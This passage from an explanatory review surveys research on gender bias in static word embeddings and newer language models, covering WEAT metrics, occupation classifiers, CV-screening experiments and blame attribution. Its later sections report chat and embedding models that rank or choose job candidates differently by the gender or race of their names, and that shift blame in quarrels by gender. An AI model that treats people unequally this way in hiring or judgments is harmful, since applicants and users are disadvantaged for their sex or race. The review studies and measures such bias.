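Some of this may not be gender bias. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic, with clothes and childcare in one group and sport in the other, and no correction should make "bra" similar to "rookie". But Gonen and Goldberg's practical point doesn't depend on what caused the groups. A program that has learned to rank CVs higher for some male-associated words can do the same for others, even if it isn't given the applicant's sex.

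*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* gives another example of a correction that looks better on one test than on another. Removing the "himself"–"herself" direction from GloVe lowered the correlation between the gender associations of occupations and British employment figures from more than 0.5 to 0.18, which was not significant. But it shrank the gap between male and female WEAT names in their closeness to work and family by only 37.5 per cent.

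This limits what both Rozado and his critics can conclude, because his correlation also describes only how words are spread along one line.

### Other languages and newer models

Almost all of this evidence concerns English. Puttick and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of bias in other languages, most of them on gender, and found that nearly all adapted a few methods designed for English. Fifteen used versions of WEAT, often with translated word lists.

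Translating the word lists creates new problems. The German "sie" can mean "she" or "they", so several teams dropped pronouns from their lists. In languages with grammatical gender, nouns of the same gender tend to have more similar vectors, whatever they refer to. Nearly all the Spanish nouns on the translated lists for maths, science and art are feminine, so grammar alone pulls the science words towards the words for women. One remedy is to replace "ciencia" (science) with the adjectives "científico" and "científica", which cover both genders. In some tests, grammatical gender had a larger effect than the social stereotypes the researchers were trying to measure.

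For newer language models, researchers often measure probabilities instead of distances. A common method is to give the model a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probability that it fills the blank with "he". Then they hide "programmer" as well and record the probability again. If the probability was 0.6 with "programmer" visible and 0.4 with it hidden, "programmer" made "he" 1.5 times as likely. They do the same for "she" and compare the two ratios. Dividing by the second probability corrects for "he" being a more common word than "she". The usual tests on static embeddings don't make this correction. The choice of sentences can still affect the results. In two models, researchers found larger effects with sentences like "The engineer is competent" than with neutral ones like "This is competent".

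The review contains little evidence on whether positive words are closer to women than to men in other languages. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared gender with positive and negative words in German embeddings. But their formula averages the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction, so the result can't show which gender the positive words were closer to.

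## Whether these associations lead to unequal treatment

Static embeddings can lead to unequal treatment of men and women. Researchers have found that programs using them to guess people's occupations from their biographies more often misclassify women in mostly male jobs and men in mostly female ones. The usual bias scores predict such effects poorly unless they are calculated with the same words the application uses. Bias in the newer systems that have largely replaced static embeddings varies in direction. Text-embedding models favoured men's names more often than women's when ranking CVs, while most of the chat models in later studies favoured women.

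### From a vector to a decision

Some programs compare vectors directly, for example to rank CVs by their cosine similarity to a job advertisement. Any difference between the vectors for "Mary" and "John" then directly affects the ranking, as in the hypothetical search engine described by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

Other programs pass the vectors to a classifier, which learns from labelled examples. A simple classifier averages the vectors of the words in a text and multiplies the average by a list of learned weights to get a score for each occupation. If a text has n different words and "she" replaces "he", the score for "surgeon" changes by

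(weights for "surgeon") · (she − he) / n

The embedding determines the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he", but the weights come from the training examples. If the weights are at right angles to that difference, replacing "he" with "she" doesn't change the score, however biased the embedding is. If most surgeons in the examples were men, the weights will probably give "she" a lower score than "he". The vector for "surgeon" isn't used in this calculation, so its well-known closeness to the vectors for male words may be irrelevant.

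Dividing by n makes a single pronoun matter less in a long text. A lower score changes the decision only if another occupation's score was close behind.

Names can have the same effect as pronouns. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes an experimental CV screener, one version of which used Google's word2vec vectors. Its sample CV includes the applicant's name. *What's in a Name?* (2019) grouped the names in a collection of biographies by their vectors, and some groups were mostly women's names while another was mostly men's. A program can therefore pick up an applicant's sex from the name, even without a label for it.

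### Guessing occupations from biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence on static embeddings in use. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, removed the opening sentence of each, which names the occupation, and trained programs to guess the occupation from the rest. Recruiters might use such a program to find candidates.

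One version used no embedding and recorded only which words occurred. A second averaged fastText vectors, and a third fed them into a neural network. The researchers then deleted first names, swapped words like "he" and "she", and counted how many predictions changed. For each occupation, they also measured how much more often each version classified women correctly than men, and correlated this gap with women's share of the occupation.

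| Version | Guesses changed by the swap | Correlation with women's share | Correlation after removing names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, no embedding | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network with fastText vectors | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With averaged vectors, swapping the pronouns changed the guessed occupation for about 12,000 of the 99,335 test biographies. This is unequal treatment by almost any definition, because two biographies that differ only in their pronouns should get the same answer. But the neural network also started from fastText vectors, and its guesses changed less than half as often. The correlation was about as high without any embedding, because a program can learn from the biographies themselves that "she" is rare among surgeons. The bias therefore did not require an embedding, and the size of the embedding's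 effect depended heavily on the rest of the program.

The paper's best-known example comes from the version without an embedding, which correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test and 11.6 per cent of those correctly identified. If three such programs were used in sequence, each passing on only the surgeons it correctly identified, and the gap stayed the same, women's share would fall to about 7 per cent.

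The programs were about as accurate after De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns, so these clues to gender added little, even if one could defend using them because most surgeons are men. Removing them narrowed the gaps between men and women but did not close them. Words such as "husband" and "women" still carried some gender information, and a program could guess a person's sex correctly about two thirds of the time in a sample balanced by sex and occupation.

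In a further test, the researchers trained the neural network on biographies without pronouns, then gave it biographies that contained "she". The network still weighted the word heavily. The researchers attribute this to the embedding, which already contained a vector for "she", so deleting the word from the training biographies didn't remove the embedding's information about it.

### Whether bias scores predict biased decisions

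Many researchers assumed that an embedding's WEAT score predicts how an application built with it will behave, which would let engineers test an embedding before using it. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made some more biased and others less. One method was to delete sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text, and another was to move the finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then built applications with each embedding and compared its WEAT score with the applications' errors.

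One application was coreference resolution, which means identifying whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. A biased program does worse when the sentence has "she" instead. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

For coreference, WEAT scores correlated moderately with bias when the program used word2vec, but had no significant correlation with it when the program used fastText. For hate speech detection, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers should test applications directly and not use WEAT to judge whether they have reduced bias.

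Their comparison was weakened by a mismatch between the WEAT lists, which compared careers with family, or maths and science with the arts, and the coreference test, which was about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the study with 45 embeddings and also calculated WEAT with words from each application's test data. The table gives the range of rank correlations for gender bias in English.

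| Words used for WEAT | Coreference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The usual gender lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the application's test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

When WEAT used words that matched those in the coreference test, it predicted coreference bias very well. This is good evidence that an association between "physician" and "he" in a static embedding can affect what a program does. The correlations may somewhat overstate how well WEAT predicts bias, because the researchers created much of the variation by moving words of this kind closer together or further apart. Even a WEAT score of zero doesn't guarantee a fair program, since the embedding could still produce a gap of about ten percentage points between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

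The hate-speech results relate more closely to Rozado's argument about negative words. The matching word lists measured whether male or female words were nearer to hateful ones. If male words are nearer, a detector should flag tweets about men more readily, catching more real abuse of men but also raising more false alarms. The correlations were in the expected direction but weak. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. A classifier that considers the whole tweet may therefore depend less on the position of any one word.

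How well a bias score predicts a language model's applied bias also depends on the choice of words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a score predicted applied bias well when calculated on one dataset but explained only 2.5 per cent of the variance when calculated on another.

### Who is harmed, and how

Blodgett and colleagues ask anyone who reports bias to say who it harms and how. They distinguish harms of allocation, such as losing a job or a loan, from harms of representation, such as a demeaning portrayal. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 21 per cent cited harms of allocation as a reason for the work, but only four papers proposed ways to measure or reduce such harms. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to mention unfair CV screening without measuring it, and the survey quotes Bolukbasi and colleagues as an example.

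The evidence partly supports the claim that these associations lead to unequal treatment of women. A recruiter's software could harm women in mostly male occupations by failing to find them, and the biographies study measured how often this happened in an experiment. But the programs in that experiment also overlooked men in mostly female occupations such as nursing. To call this a bias against women overall, critics would have to show that women lose more by it, for instance because the mostly male jobs pay better.

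The mistakes in the biographies study offer a little support for that. The program got some men's jobs right only when their pronouns were changed to female ones. Its most common errors for these men included calling a paralegal an attorney and an interior designer an architect. For women whose jobs it got right only with male pronouns, they included calling a rapper a model and a pastor a teacher. The men's mistaken titles tend to be more prestigious than their real ones. However, each of these errors made up less than 15 per cent of its group, and they come from the version of the program without an embedding. The women's errors also include calling surgeons professors, which is not clearly a less prestigious title.

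Rozado's case is harder to complete because none of the studies here tests whether the closeness of negative words to male words makes a program treat men worse. The hate-speech experiment did find one disadvantage for men: before any adjustment, the English detectors' detection rate was six percentage points lower for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women. Closeness between male and hateful words should have made the detectors catch more of the abuse aimed at men, so something else probably caused this gap.

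False alarms depended on the type of embedding. When the fastText detector flagged a tweet, it was right ten percentage points more often if the tweet was aimed at men than if it was aimed at women. The word2vec detector was right four points more often for tweets aimed at women. Both embeddings came from tweets, so the choice of method alone can determine which sex gets less accurate treatment.

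Blodgett and colleagues also argue that a demeaning portrayal is a harm even if nobody loses a job. By that standard, critics could object to "homemaker" being near women without testing a CV screener, and Rozado could equally object to "murderer" being near men. But hardly anyone reads word vectors, so the portrayal can offend or mislead people only if a product displays it, perhaps in search suggestions or a translation.

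### Text-embedding models and men's names

Text-embedding models are the modern models most similar to static embeddings. They compute one vector for a whole document, and software compares these vectors by cosine similarity, as it does with static embeddings. But each word's contribution to the vector depends on its context, so results from these models only resemble results from static embeddings.

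Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three such models, all based on the language model Mistral-7B. They took 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and put a name at the top of each CV. For each job description, they selected the 10 per cent of CVs most similar to it and tested whether men's or women's names were over-represented.

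Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests. Men's names did significantly better in 14, women's names did significantly better in three, and the other ten showed no significant difference. These counts don't show how large the differences were. Even a small difference could matter, because CVs from the right occupation scored only 0.044 higher on average than CVs from the wrong one.

The pattern did not follow job stereotypes. In one of the three models, women's names did better than men's for engineers, sales workers and marketing managers, although women are only about 15 per cent of American engineers. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat men as the default in every occupation. If so, the result fits the association between men and "engineer" less well than it fits the finding that "person" lies nearer to "man" than to "woman".

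When the names are separated by race, women did better in seven tests and men in five among White names, while women did better in 18 and men in four among Black names. Men led overall even though women led within each race. This can happen because the tenth selected from a mixed pool need not resemble the tenth selected from each race's own pool, and the researchers note that race and gender biases do not simply add up. Still, the separate results make it hard to describe these models as generally biased against women. Black men did worst, trailing White men in all 27 tests.

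Some of the results also depended on features unrelated to merit. When a CV contained only a name and a job title, the number of significant gender differences rose from 17 to 23, and all of the increase favoured women. This fits the reasoning that averaging vectors gives a name more weight in a short text. For race, the choice of names could reverse the outcome. The main tests used White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones, to match the American population. When the names were equally common, Black names were favoured in more tests than White ones.

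### Chat models and women's names

A recruiter can give a chat model a CV and ask for a decision, without comparing vectors by cosine similarity. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 chat models to choose between two candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 occupations. Chat models had also written the CVs and job descriptions. Rozado gave each model every pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time.

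The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of about 30,700 decisions, and all 22 favoured women by a significant margin. A model that judged only the CVs would pick the same CV when the names were swapped, and so would choose the woman once and the man once. To reach 56.9 per cent, the models must have chosen the woman both times in at least about 14 per cent of the pairs, where the name or something else unrelated to the CVs decided the outcome.

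When the models instead scored each CV from 1 to 10 on its own, women's average score was negligibly higher. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model adds a small bonus for a woman's name and the differences in quality between paired CVs follow a bell curve. A bonus of 0.17 standard deviations would be enough for women to win 56.9 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation were half a point on the ten-point scale, that bonus would be less than a tenth of a point.

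Paired choices have the weakness that the order of the candidates can affect the result. Most of the models in Rozado's study leaned towards whichever candidate came first. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models preferred earlier options when all the options were good and later ones when they were poor. Swapping the names keeps this from favouring either sex on average, but a real recruiter would probably ask only once, so the order could still affect who is chosen.

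In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 13 models whether to invite a single candidate to a telephone interview, rather than which of two candidates to choose. They used about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. Each invented candidate had a male and a female version with the same qualifications, which gave 48,048 comparisons per model.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited men more often than women, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models invited women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies changed the later stage of training, in which a chat model learns what kinds of answers people approve of. This is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself. The researchers consider a preference for either sex unfair.

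Other studies have had mixed results. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which models also recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several studies that found a preference for women, but also one in which ChatGPT reproduced the male slant of job advertisements. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the advertisement is worded. This fits Kitahara and Yamaguchi's results, in which women scored clearly higher only for cooperative jobs.

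*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also tests CVs with no name, which the others do not. Compared with these, one model scored both men and women lower on a weak CV, and another scored both higher on a strong one. A test that compares only men with women would miss such effects.

### Why the CV studies disagree

The three most detailed studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Wilson and Caliskan | Rozado | Gao and colleagues |
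|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 3 text-embedding models | 22 chat models | 13 chat models |
| Task | Select the CVs most similar to a job description | Choose between two CVs | Say yes or no to one candidate |
| CVs | Real, with names added | Written by chat models | Invented |
| Result | Men ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 | Women chosen 56.9% of the time | Men ahead in 1 model, women in 10, no clear gap in 2 |

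The figures of 51.9 per cent (14 out of 27) and 56.9 per cent are not comparable, because the first is the share of statistical tests that favoured men and the second is the share of choices that went to women.

Differences in training most likely explain the opposite directions. Text-embedding models are trained to place matching documents close together, which does little to discourage treating men as the default. Developers also train chat models to behave acceptably in conversation, which may have pushed them past neutrality into favouring women. Consistent with this, the only text-embedding model that favoured women's names in the combined tests was GritLM, whose developers had also trained it to generate text. That is a single model, so it may be a coincidence.

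The names used may also explain why the results differ. Wilson and Caliskan chose names that people strongly associate with Black or White Americans, while Rozado asked ChatGPT for popular names. Running the same names and CVs through both kinds of system would show how much each difference matters.

There is much less evidence about the products that employers buy. Wilson and Caliskan report that most are closed to outside researchers. They mention one audit, done with the vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, though its assumptions make the result hard to generalize. They also note that Amazon abandoned an experimental screening tool that discriminated against women. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against women, Black applicants and older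 workers. The ruling does not establish that the claims are true.

### Word associations in language models

Researchers often lack access to a chat model's vectors, but they can still test it for associations like those in WEAT. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) describes a test by Bai and colleagues that asks a model to match words such as "home", "career", "art" and "science" to one of two names, such as Julia and Ben. The answers reportedly predict biased behaviour better than measurements of the model's vectors do.

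Abramski and colleagues developed a different method, which links the words a model gives in response to cues into a network and simulates how thinking of one word brings others to mind. Psychologists have long collected such responses from people, so the same calculation works for people and models and, unlike WEAT, puts their results on the same scale. Across gender, religion, ethnicity and other topics, the models' biases matched people's in some respects and differed in others.

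Even a good measure of association does not measure treatment. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's association score can change while its behaviour stays the same. A chat model could match the name Julia with "home" and still choose Julia's CV, because its training to avoid discrimination may affect hiring decisions more than it affects word-association tasks.

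### Blame in everyday quarrels

Rozado's original claim was about negative words, and the closest test of it in newer systems is about blame. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, covering every combination of male or female writer and male or female other party. Four language models then judged who was at fault.

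| Model | Verdicts changed by gender | Share of changes favouring women | Net shift towards women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 5.2% | 73% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 64% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | 5.2% |

The net shift subtracts the changes that favoured men. Most verdicts stayed the same whatever the gender, and 27 to 36 per cent of the changes favoured men, so the preference for women was consistent but modest.

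The other party's gender mattered more than the writer's. Female writers had 9 to 52 per cent lower odds of being blamed, depending on the model. If the other party was a woman, the writer's odds of being blamed were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high. The net change in verdicts was smaller than these multiples suggest, because they describe the change in odds within a given quarrel, and in most quarrels the verdict was too clear for gender to alter it. In one example, a male writer refused to move near his partner's university because of the cost. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

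That example also turns a gay couple into a straight one, which could itself affect the verdict. But this can't explain the overall result, because the models also blamed female writers more than male writers when the other party was a woman. In those cases, changing the writer from a man to a woman turns a straight couple into a lesbian one.

The results resemble the women-are-wonderful effect and fit Rozado's view that men can get worse treatment. They don't confirm his explanation, since the experiment did not measure word vectors or closeness to negative words. Sharma and colleagues also note an overlap with benevolent sexism, because the models seem to treat women as needing protection. That protection does not help all women equally, and the models are more likely to blame a woman who has quarrelled with another woman than one who has quarrelled with a man.
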